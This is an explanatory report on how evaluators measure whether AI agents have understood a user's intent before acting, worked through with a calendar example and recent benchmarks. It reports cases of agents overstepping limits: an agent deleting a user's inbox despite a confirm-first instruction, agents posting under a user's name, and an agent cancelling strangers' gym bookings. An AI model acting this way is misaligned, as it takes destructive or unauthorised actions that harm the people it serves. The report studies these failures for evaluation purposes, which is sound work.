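# Measuring how completely an AI has understood a user's intent before it acts

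## What it means for an AI to understand a request

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a command line, that let it carry out tasks. People give agents short instructions that leave out much of what they expect. Before the agent changes anything, an evaluator measures how completely it has understood the user by comparing its interpretation of the task with what the user wants. The evaluator may score the agent's questions, have the agent predict the user's decisions, or let the user correct the agent's account of the task.

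The request is what the user writes or says. The intent is what the user wants done, including the conditions they would insist on but did not state. Context is everything else the agent can consult, including earlier messages, stored memory, files, the documentation of its tools, and the results of its steps so far. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives "Delete old documents to free up space" as an example of a request that leaves out part of the intent. Hardly anyone who writes that wants to lose an active project or the only copy of a file.

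### The calendar example

Maya, an invented user, tells her agent: "Move my Friday meetings to next week." The agent can read and edit her calendars and send invitations. Her sentence leaves out six things she would insist on:

- Which calendar: only the work calendar counts, and the dentist's appointment on her personal one stays.
- Outside guests: the call with a client may move only once the client has agreed to a new time.
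- Recurring series: the weekly team meeting moves this once, while the series stays on Fridays.
- Notification: colleagues get an updated invitation for every meeting that moves.
- Time zone: Maya works in New York but spends next week in London, so the new times must fall within London working hours.
- One fixed meeting: the budget review stays on Friday, because the board needs its figures that evening.

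A colleague who had sat next to Maya for a year would get most of this right without being told, so she is not being careless.

### When a request is underspecified

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, where a word or sentence itself has two meanings. Maya's sentence is barely ambiguous but still underspecified, and how underspecified it is depends on what else the agent can see. For example, if her calendar shows a flight to London on Sunday and a return the following Saturday, that settles the time zone without any change to her wording.

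In the formal version of their definition, the context supports an action only if no other action would pass the same checks. Taken literally, that is too strict for scheduling, because Tuesday at 10:00 and Tuesday at 10:30 may both be free and Maya does not care which she gets. The definition should therefore call a request underspecified if, given the available context, it still fits several courses of action and the user cares which one the AI takes. By that test, the budget review makes the request underspecified, but the choice between two free times does not.

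A missing item is information that the task needs but the request omits, leaves ambiguous or contradicts. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) call it a blocker in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether agents know when to ask for help. Missing items differ in where the agent can find the answer. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, the agent can discover the unstated requirement by looking around, as with Maya's flight. Trinh and colleagues remove the answer from everything the agent can read, so the agent has to ask. Maya's budget review is like that if nothing in the calendar marks it as fixed. An agent that never looks needs a different fix from one that never asks, though both misunderstand her.

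*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often underspecified requests cause trouble in ordinary use. The study analysed 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from 25 April to 9 May 2026 and found friction, meaning any event that impedes or slows the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of them. Of the conversations with friction, 18.8% had an underspecified request as the source. In another 42.0%, the user underspecified the request and the model then misinterpreted it. Limits of the model's capability accounted for 28.5% and invented facts for 8.3%. Underspecification therefore played a part in about 60.8% of the conversations with friction, or roughly three in ten of all conversations.

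That figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody could check them against the conversations, which stayed private. The researchers had tested their classification questions on a public set of chats instead. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for them, reports that some questions in its pilot programme worked well on the public chats but produced misleading categories on real ones. The count also misses every underspecified request where the model happened to guess right, since nothing slowed the user down.

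The sample's most important limitation for this report may be that it excludes agents such as Claude Code. In a chat, the user can see a misreading and correct it, and Shao and colleagues found such direct repair in about half of the conversations with friction. Once an agent has acted on a misreading, for example by sending invitations, the user can repair less of it.

### Lucky results and unlucky ones

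Inspecting the finished calendar can't reliably show whether the agent understood Maya. Suppose the agent settles each of the six points by habit, without noticing that there is anything to settle, and each habit happens to suit Maya four times in five, independently of the others. All six come out right with probability 0.8⁶, so about 26% of the time Maya would find a perfect calendar and wrongly conclude that the agent understood her.

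Trinh and colleagues criticise the usual benchmarks for coding agents because a lucky guess at a missing requirement earns the same score as asking about it. To make lucky guesses unlikely, they keep a task only if models that cannot ask questions pass it at most 5% of the time. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) similarly concludes, from tests in mathematics, logic and medicine, that the accuracy of the final answer does not show whether the model recognised that it lacked information. Evaluators therefore have to record that separately.

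She et al. built a guard that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent executes it. They tested the guard on 326 recorded runs that matched a benchmark's expected actions, and it stopped 13.0% of them on average. They do not call these stops false alarms, because a run can match the expected actions and still rest on an assumption the request never supported.

A bad result doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood Maya's request, either. The agent may understand that she will be in London but convert the hours in the wrong direction. The calendar service may drop an update, or Maya may change her mind on Thursday.

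### Understanding, skill and compliance

An evaluator can test whether an agent lacks skill by adding all the missing information to the request and running the task again. If the agent still fails, it could not have done the job however well it understood the request. Trinh and colleagues ran this test on four leading models of early 2026. With full information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts, compared with less than 40% when they had to work out what to ask, so lack of skill cannot explain most of the failures. On the software tasks, the models solved only 67% to 85% with full information, so a fair share of the failures there would have happened anyway.

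Disregarding a known instruction is a different fault. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She had told it to "Confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports for Fortune that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox first, and later called her trust in it a "rookie mistake".

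Yue's request was clear on the point that mattered. Had anyone measured the agent's understanding when she gave the rule, it would very likely have scored full marks, and she would still have lost the emails. It is less clear whether the agent still had access to the rule when it started deleting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* points to context compaction, in which the software compresses the model's working memory when a long session fills it, and an instruction can be lost. If that happened, what looked like disregard to Yue was, to an engineer, closer to forgetting. A score taken at the start of a long task may therefore no longer be accurate an hour later.

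Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this kind of overstepping on a larger scale in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). For each of 286 tasks, they wrote down the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions the user had not authorised. They judged completion and overstepping separately. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. Across 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software, the completion rate did not correlate with the overstepping rate.

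So finishing a task is not evidence that the agent respected its limits. The 19.2% does not measure disobedience alone, though, because the benchmark does not separate disobedience from failure to understand a limit. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply there under the user's name. The instruction did not mention posting, so the agent may have failed to infer that it shouldn't post.

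### The Genie coefficient

The best-known recent proposal for measuring the gap between request and intent is based on what the agent did. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) name their measure after both the Gini coefficient of income inequality and the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded. An evaluator asks how the law's "reasonable person" would have understood the request and whether the system acted accordingly. Schneier and Raghavan hold that only human judgment can answer this.

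They distinguish two ways of failing. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the words literally and delivers something the user never meant. Maya's agent would be a Dionysus genie if it permanently moved the whole weekly series. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does damage in the process. A later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), cites an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, and attacks by third parties do not count as genie behaviour.

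Schneier and Raghavan have outlined how to measure the coefficient but have not yet given a formula. They want to test the agent in a walled-off copy of a real system, on tasks with tempting shortcuts that it can take but a reasonable person would reject. They would score the two kinds of genie separately and together, by the agent's worst behaviour instead of its best, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model inside software that gives it more or less freedom, since they regard genie behaviour as a property of the whole system. They would never report the coefficient alone, because an agent that refuses every task, or overwhelms the user with questions, would score perfectly.

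The coefficient can't help someone decide whether to let an agent start, because it measures actions the agent has already taken. Its standard is also what a reasonable person would know, rather than everything the user intends. A reasonable person would not know that Maya's budget review has to stay on Friday, so an agent could move it without hurting its score. The coefficient can help a buyer identify agents that are dangerous to leave unsupervised, but it doesn't measure whether an agent has understood a particular request.

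Schneier and Raghavan's further claim that no major benchmark measures whether an AI "does what you mean" is overstated. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter reply, objects that people have tried to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and earlier benchmarks support this. *Tell Me More!* (2024) introduced a benchmark of vague agent tasks, annotated with the details each one lacks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter published another five months before the Genie essay, with 205 scenarios that test requirements users expect but never state. The best of the 16 models tested at the time satisfied all the criteria in 48.3% of the scenarios. The proposal is new mainly in scoring by worst behaviour and by harm.

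The newsletter's other objection is that the trouble comes from underspecified requests combined with too much authority, and that evaluators should observe whether an agent seeks approval before taking a consequential step it was not cleared to take. This is sound advice for limiting damage, but it does not replace a measure of understanding, because an agent with permission to edit only one calendar can still move the budget review.

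### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the measures used before an agent acts compare a list of what it believes the user wants with a list of what the user requires. Suppose Maya's agent writes down eight things it believes she wants before changing her calendar. Four match her requirements: work calendar only, this week's team meeting only, updated invitations, and London hours. The agent invented the other four, such as a preference for mornings. It also missed her requirements about the client's agreement and the budget review.

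Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct, here 4 of 8, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the user's requirements that the agent found, here 4 of 6, or 0.67. With every requirement counted equally, recall is the same thing as coverage, the share of the user's requirements that the agent's understanding includes. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / 1.17 ≈ 0.57

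The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, which makes it hard to game. An agent that hits all six requirements by listing forty guesses has a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26. Trinh and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a missing item, and recall is the share of missing items that the questions resolve. In their illustration, an agent that needs fifty questions to resolve four out of five items scores 14.5%.

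F1 counts every missed requirement equally, however serious the consequences. Maya's agent forgot the budget review, which leaves the board without its figures. It would have scored the same 0.57 if it had remembered the review and forgotten the invitations, which would only have annoyed some colleagues. Weighting each requirement by the harm of missing it fixes this. But even a weighted score requires someone to have written down the six requirements first, and a real user in Maya's position would not have done that.

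## Deciding what the AI's understanding will be scored against

A real evaluation needs a reference standard in place of Maya's list of six requirements. This is a record of what the user wants, and the evaluator scores the AI's understanding against it. The standard can come from the user's later decisions, a complete request with known items removed, the judgment of reasonable outsiders, or a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user. An AI can score well against one of these and badly against another, so a coverage figure means little unless the evaluator names the standard used.

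### The user's later decisions

Here the evaluator puts concrete situations to Maya and records what she decides. Her decisions can reveal the budget review, which no outsider would guess, and requirements she would never have written down, since most people find it easier to notice a problem with a calendar than to describe the calendar they want.

Asking Maya takes her time, and the evaluator can't reuse her answers for anyone else. Her decisions also cover only the situations the evaluator thought to show her, and people sometimes contradict their own stated rules. The evaluator should record her decision before she sees what the agent did. If she first sees that the review has already moved to Monday and the board has accepted, she may let the change pass.

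### A complete request with items removed

An evaluator can also start from a full description of a task and remove details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details and gave each one an importance weight between 0 and 1 and a yes/no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?". The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 of the details, and a model rewrote the rest as a short, natural request for an image. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the horse and buggy painted on it.

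Because the researchers chose what to hide, they know exactly what the assistant has not been told. Each case also takes little work to create once a sufficiently detailed text exists. But only 479 of the 2,000 descriptions they started with yielded the minimum of 20 details, and nobody has such a text for Maya's Friday.

The standard misses whatever the original writer left out. The procedure also hides important details more often than trivial ones, whereas people often leave out what seems obvious to them, as Pranav M R and colleagues remark. Maya doesn't mention her personal calendar because it never occurs to her that anyone would touch it. An assistant might guess obvious omissions like that one and still do badly on the details the procedure hides, so a score on those details is better for comparing assistants than for predicting how well one will serve her.

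### Reasonable outsiders

Outsiders can judge a recorded task without access to the user, so they are the natural choice when the user is unavailable or never existed. The guard described earlier was tested against hand-annotated recordings of agents at work. It misjudged 2.1% of the runs that departed from what the user wanted, compared with 44.3% for a language model without the guard's framework. In one example from that study, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it. An outsider can't know whether this user wanted to pay, but can see that the request left this open.

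Outsiders are therefore better at judging whether a request is underspecified than at supplying what is missing, a weakness they share with the Genie coefficient. Using several outsiders doesn't solve this, because they can all agree and still be wrong about Maya.

Research on emotion labels has run into the same difficulty. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers attached to their own posts with the labels that other people gave them, and found limits to how well outsiders could identify those emotions. The researchers kept some of the writers' labels that looked spurious, because nobody else can verify what a writer felt. Similarly, Maya's word is better evidence of her intent than an outsider's, but an evaluator has nothing further to check it against.

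### A simulated user

A simulated user makes it possible to test thousands of conversations overnight. It usually works from the full version of the request, so it has no information about what anyone wants beyond that text. It turns the text into conversation, and it can do that badly. When Pranav M R and colleagues audited their simulator, 15% of its answers to the assistant they later tried on people stated no preference. They had instructed it to answer this way whenever the description didn't cover the question, but a person might well have had a preference. They had also instructed it to reveal one detail at a time, yet 31% of the answers revealed two or more.

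*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the user on the same 165 tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely seemed unsure, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Giving information early is especially harmful when measuring understanding, because the simulator gives the agent information it should have noticed was missing.

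Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the user, which moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also gave 18 of the tasks to people. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator may also misrepresent some groups of users more than others.

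In both studies, the human participants played customers whose wishes the researchers had written. The results therefore show how simulators differ from people in conversation, but not how a simulator's fixed script differs from what somebody like Maya wants, which is probably the larger gap. Simulated users and removed items are good enough for comparing many agents cheaply, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent understood Maya needs at least some of her own decisions.

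### What "complete" is relative to

No standard contains everything a user requires. Maya would also object to a meeting at three in the morning, an insulting invitation, a meeting with a stranger, and countless other things. Pranav M R and colleagues compare the problem to Borges's story of mapmakers whose perfect map grows as large as the empire. A practical way to limit the standard is to include only requirements the agent could plausibly break with the actions available to it. If the agent can't write its own invitation texts, for example, the standard doesn't need a requirement about insults.

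Completeness, like underspecification, depends on context, so the evaluator should decide what the agent can see before deciding what it should have understood.

The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the requirements. Suppose the agent understands everything except the budget review, so it covers five of six requirements, or 83%. If the evaluator splits "colleagues get an updated invitation for every meeting that moves" into four requirements, one per meeting, the same agent covers eight of nine, or 89%, without having understood anything more. A result of "83% complete" is therefore unhelpful to other people unless the evaluator also states what it was scored against, as in "five of the six requirements that Maya confirmed on Monday, given access to her calendars."

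A stricter score counts a request as understood only if the agent has settled every required point. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask useful questions, reports such a score on two sets of requests from the AskBench benchmark. The trained agent resolved every point in 34.87% of the requests with missing information, but answered 48.37% correctly. At least 13.5% of these requests therefore ended in a correct answer with something still unresolved, like the lucky result in the calendar example. The same gap appears on requests with false premises, where the figures were 51.49% and 61.27%.

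### Requirements that do not exist yet

Sometimes the user has not formed a view for the AI to recover. Suppose the client can meet only on Thursday at 7 p.m. London time. Maya has never considered whether she would give up an evening for this client, and what she decides may depend on how the agent asks.

Psychologists have studied this problem since the late 1960s. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, argues that people often construct preferences while someone is eliciting them, instead of reporting preferences they already had. His best-known evidence comes from experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets:

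- An 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24.
- A 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of the players who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher. Players seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Economists tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but they kept reproducing it.

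The effect also appears outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. If the method of asking can change preferences that much, an evaluator who asks Maya for her requirements may be partly creating them. Slovic quotes an earlier proposal he wrote with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, that people who elicit values should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects.

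Slovic himself limits this claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested how experience makes preferences stable. They used annoying noises, which nobody had practice in choosing between, and varied the loudness, the length and the payment for listening. Preferences settled fastest among participants who had to make real trade-offs, and repeated choices stabilised them further. Maya has been rescheduling meetings for years, so she knows that her dentist's appointment stays where it is, and she would say so however anyone asked.

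In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson goes further and argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift add that several famous demonstrations of construction only work if people already have a stable order of preference. For example, adding a clearly inferior option can push people towards the option that beats it, but only if they can tell which is better. They concede that it is hard to test whether a choice came from a stable or a constructed preference. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a response to Simonson, holds that construction and stability are compatible and that his notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear.

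An evaluator can check whether a preference is stable without settling where preferences come from. The evaluator can ask Maya about the same requirement twice, some days apart and in different forms. If her answers agree, the requirement is stable enough to score. If they don't, the agent should not lose marks for failing to predict an answer she didn't have, but it should get credit for noticing that the point was open.

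### Weighting requirements by what they cost

Suppose Maya estimates, for each of her six requirements, how many minutes of work she would do to avoid a mistake:

| Requirement | Cost of missing it (minutes) | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget review stays on Friday | 900 | 90% |
| Client agrees before the call moves | 50 | 5% |
| New times fit London working hours | 15 | 1.5% |
| Weekly series stays on Fridays | 15 | 1.5% |
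| Colleagues get updated invitations | 10 | 1% |
| Personal calendar stays untouched | 10 | 1% |

Weighted coverage is the share of the total cost that belongs to requirements the agent understood:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of minutes lost if requirement i is missed, and xᵢ is 1 if the agent's understanding includes that requirement and 0 if not. The agent that missed only the budget review now scores 100/1000, or 10%, while an agent that missed only the invitations scores 99%. Both would score 83% if all requirements counted equally. The agent from the earlier F1 example, which missed both the client's agreement and the budget review, falls from 67% to 5%. Splitting the invitations into four requirements no longer changes the scores, provided the evaluator also splits their 10 minutes.

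Pranav M R and colleagues use the same formula and found that the weights hardly mattered in their data. Across 15 test conditions, weighted and equal counts correlated at 0.985 or above and ranked the conditions identically. In the caution-sign example, the weights of the hidden details run from 0.5 to 0.9, so the most important detail carries 17% of the hidden total, compared with 12.5% under equal counting. Weights that similar can't make much difference. Evaluators may still need weights when details differ more in importance, as in Maya's case, where the budget review is worth 90 times as much as the invitations.

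The weights are the least reliable part of the calculation. A language model assigned them in the image study, and asking Maya for a figure in minutes is a pricing task, like the ones that produced the casino reversals. Her ranking of the requirements is probably more reliable than her numbers. An evaluator can ask her to compare requirements in pairs, then check whether the conclusion holds when the largest weight is halved. Here it does, since at 450 minutes the budget review would still account for 82% of the possible loss. The formula also assumes that losses add up, which isn't always true. If the client call should never have moved, it hardly matters whether its new time suits London.

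### When understanding is good enough

An agent could raise its coverage by asking Maya about everything, but she would soon do the job herself. Understanding is sufficient when one more question would cost more than the errors it is expected to prevent. Suppose a question costs c and fully resolves a doubt. Without the question, the agent is wrong with probability p, and the error costs L, so the expected loss is p × L. The agent should ask when

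p × L > c, or p > c/L

For the client call, L is 50 minutes. If Maya takes 2 minutes to read and answer a question, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%, and the agent should ask if it estimates more than a 4% chance that the client has to agree first. For the invitations, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. For the budget review, it is 2/900, or about 0.2%. No agent can credibly estimate its own error rate that precisely, so in practice the agent should always ask whether any meeting has to stay on Friday.

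A single question can also address several doubts. If the agent estimates a 10% chance of being wrong about the invitations and an 8% chance of being wrong about the weekly series, the expected losses are 1 minute and 1.2 minutes. Neither loss justifies its own question, but one question covering both is just worth asking.

Most answers leave some doubt. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an error about the client at 10% and expects Maya's answer to lower it to 4% on average. Asking then saves an expected 0.06 × 50 = 3 minutes, which is still more than the time the question takes. If Maya replies only half the time, the expected saving drops to 1.5 minutes and the question is no longer worth asking.

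That last result shows a weakness in the definition. The agent's understanding now counts as "sufficient" because asking became less useful, not because the agent learned more, and it still has a 10% chance of upsetting the client. An evaluator should therefore report the remaining expected loss alongside the verdict on asking, and the agent should have the option of not acting. While Maya is on the plane, it can move the internal meetings and leave the client call alone. If Maya instead can't answer because she doesn't care, L is close to zero and the agent may choose for her.

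L depends on whether the action can be undone. If the agent has only pencilled in a new time and nobody has seen it, a mistake about the client might take 5 minutes to repair, and the threshold rises to 40%. Once the client has received a cancellation, L is back at 50. The same doubt can therefore be acceptable when the agent drafts a change but not when it sends one, so evaluators need to say at which step they measured.

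### From LookOut to learned questions

An early application of the threshold was LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. One of Horvitz's principles was that a system unsure of the user's intentions should ask, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user.

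Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the system acted and whether the user wanted it to. Acting is worthwhile above the probability at which its expected value equals that of doing nothing:

p* = harm of unwanted action / (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

If opening an unwanted calendar window does 1 unit of harm and opening a wanted one brings 3 units of benefit, LookOut should act once the probability that the user wants it reaches 25%. If the system can also ask, there are two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. The rule c/L expresses the upper threshold as a chance of error. With Maya's figures for the client call, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 96% sure, which means a chance of error below 4%.

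Horvitz also saw that the drawbacks of each choice change with the situation. For example, interrupting someone is more disruptive when they are concentrating. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing the day, so a mistake would do less harm.

LookOut considered one possible goal at a time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) extends the calculation to language models that face many possible intents. The model lists the possible intents and assigns each a probability. For each candidate question, it lists the possible answers, finds the best action after each, and averages the values of those actions. The question's value is that average minus the value of the best action now, and the agent asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.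 Averaging also accounts for partial answers, since an answer that wouldn't change the agent's choice adds nothing to the question's value.

Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal guesses worth 1 point with diagnoses worth 10, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for an agent that asked questions until its confidence passed the best fixed threshold. This makes sense because one threshold can't suit both kinds of task. The evaluator doesn't have to tune a threshold, but someone still has to supply the costs, and the probabilities are the model's own estimates.

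A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose what to do. Huang and colleagues give the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them, but asking about the arrival deadline does. They therefore measure how much a question changes a particular agent's results. From the same point in a conversation, they run the task several times with the question and several times without it, then subtract the average result without it from the average result with it. In the runs without it, the agent can still ask questions of its own. The question has no value if the agent ignores the answer, and its value can be negative if the agent misuses the answer.

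Huang and colleagues also tried choosing which questions the agent practised in training by the information gained about the user, instead of by this measured value. The agent did worse in all six settings they compared, and in two of them it did worse than with no guidance. The method needs many runs from the same starting point with the same user goal, so they tested it only on simulated users.

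Pranav M R and colleagues, writing in October 2026, start from the same value-of-information idea and score the omitted part of the intent. Their "recovered utility" is weighted coverage of the hidden details alone. An assistant that asked nothing recovered 14.8% of them by guessing. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the same assistant recovered 27.7%, so its questions added about 13 percentage points. After training against a simulated user, it recovered 78.2% when it could ask and 13.6% when it could not, which shows that training improved its questions but not its guessing. These figures count all details equally, which, as noted, made no practical difference.

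When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked fewer questions and recovered between 7 and 13 points less on average. Whether they stopped too early depends on how much each extra question should count against them, and the training reward included no penalty for questions. The study shows that a model can learn what to ask, but not that it can learn to tell when its understanding is sufficient.

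The researchers also ran 456 rounds with 76 people, who each wrote requests for an image matching a photograph they could see. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their final descriptions also moved about twice as far towards the reference description, on a measure of similarity in meaning. But the questions were around 21 words longer and the dialogues contained more words overall, so the number of questions is a poor stand-in for c.

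Pranav M R and colleagues could not report recovered utility for these rounds because people wrote their own requests, and nobody had a list of what they had left out. The researchers had to use similarity to the photograph and its description instead. Participants at least had a fixed target to look at whenever the assistant asked something. Maya has nothing like that for next week, and she may not know what she thinks about Thursday evening until the client proposes it.

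## Predicting the user's decisions on cases not yet discussed

A held-out case is a concrete situation that Maya and the agent have never discussed. For each case, she records her decision, the agent predicts it from their conversation, and the evaluator counts how often the prediction matches the decision.

### Running the test

For Maya's calendar, the evaluator would take these steps:

1. Before the conversation, collect 40 cases and hide them from the agent. Each case could describe a meeting from one of her past Fridays, with its guests and purpose, and ask whether the agent should move it to next week.
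2. Let Maya and the agent talk for a fixed time, such as five minutes, and keep the transcript.
3. Have Maya decide all the cases on her own, before she sees any prediction.
4. Give the agent the transcript and one case at a time, without her answers, and have it state the probability that she would say yes.
5. Score the predictions against her decisions, then do the same for a copy of the model that hasn't seen the transcript.

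Maya shouldn't adjust her decisions to suit the agent. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people write instructions for an AI and later make choices that the AI would try to predict. They didn't tell participants that the AI would be tested against these choices, because people might then have chosen whatever matched their instructions.

### The 2023 study

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of the test in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people and used GPT-4 both to ask the questions and make the predictions. The study covered three domains: which online articles a person wants to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

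Each participant had up to five minutes to convey their preferences. Some answered GPT-4's open questions, some answered its yes/no questions, and some judged edge cases it invented. Others described their preferences in writing without help or, in the article domain only, labelled articles from an existing collection. Everyone then gave their own decisions on the test cases.

Li and colleagues scored each prediction by p(correct), the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model puts the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when the person says no. They recalculated the average gain in p(correct) after each minute and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the model learns early. Over five minutes, a model that gains 0.10 during the first minute and then learns nothing has an area of 0.45, while one that gains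 the same 0.10 steadily has an area of 0.25.

The p(correct) score rewards overconfidence. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that Maya would move a meeting. Reporting 0.7 gives it an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but reporting 1.0 gives it 0.70. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. In this example, the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30.

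All three kinds of questioning significantly improved predictions about articles and moral judgments, compared with no conversation. For email addresses, only asking about invented edge cases did. Questioning also beat people's own written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons of the area score. But with only 19 to 31 people per condition, Li and colleagues found significant advantages over the other methods only for articles and email addresses, so the study does not show that questioning predicts moral judgments better than written descriptions do.

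The test needs cases on which people differ, or the model could do well without learning anything about the user. Li and colleagues measured the disagreement between participants as entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when they split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits. A question with that entropy splits people about 77 to 23, so a model that always gave the more popular answer would be right about three times in four.

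In the email domain, predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information. This may have been noise, but some participants also contradicted their own descriptions. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu" when it came up as a test case. People also tended to overrate their descriptions. In the article domain, their average rating of how well they had covered their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 after they saw the test cases.

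GPT-4 was simply prompted to ask informative questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) instead calculates which question should reveal most about the user. This led to higher-rated film recommendations, though the 200 users were simulated and the judge was a language model. Other later work has changed the test more, adding stronger comparisons and giving the AI different kinds of evidence about the user.

### What a score of 85% means

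Suppose we count any probability above 0.5 as a predicted yes, and the agent predicts 34 of Maya's 40 decisions correctly. Its accuracy is 85%, but with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93% (by Wilson's method).

A model that has never heard from Maya might get 28 of the same cases right, or 70%, because many people would decide them as she does. The conversation then closed half of the remaining gap:

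(85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.5

Both versions answered the same cases, so the evaluator should look at where they differ. If the conversation corrected six predictions and made none wrong, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and made two wrong, the net gain is still six, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

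A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a true error rate of 5% has nearly a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 60 cases without a mistake (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a perfect score on that many cases is still compatible with an error rate near 5%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake. For the budget review, asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.2%. Ruling that out would take well over a thousand cases without a mistake, so case tests can't justify leaving out the question.

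These figures assume that the cases are independent, but five versions of the same client call are closer to one case than to five. An evaluator also learns little about other users from one user's cases, so comparing agents in general requires many people as well as many cases. Even a few dozen people give only a rough estimate. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), accuracy on one choice problem with 44 people was 59%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%.

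### Baselines

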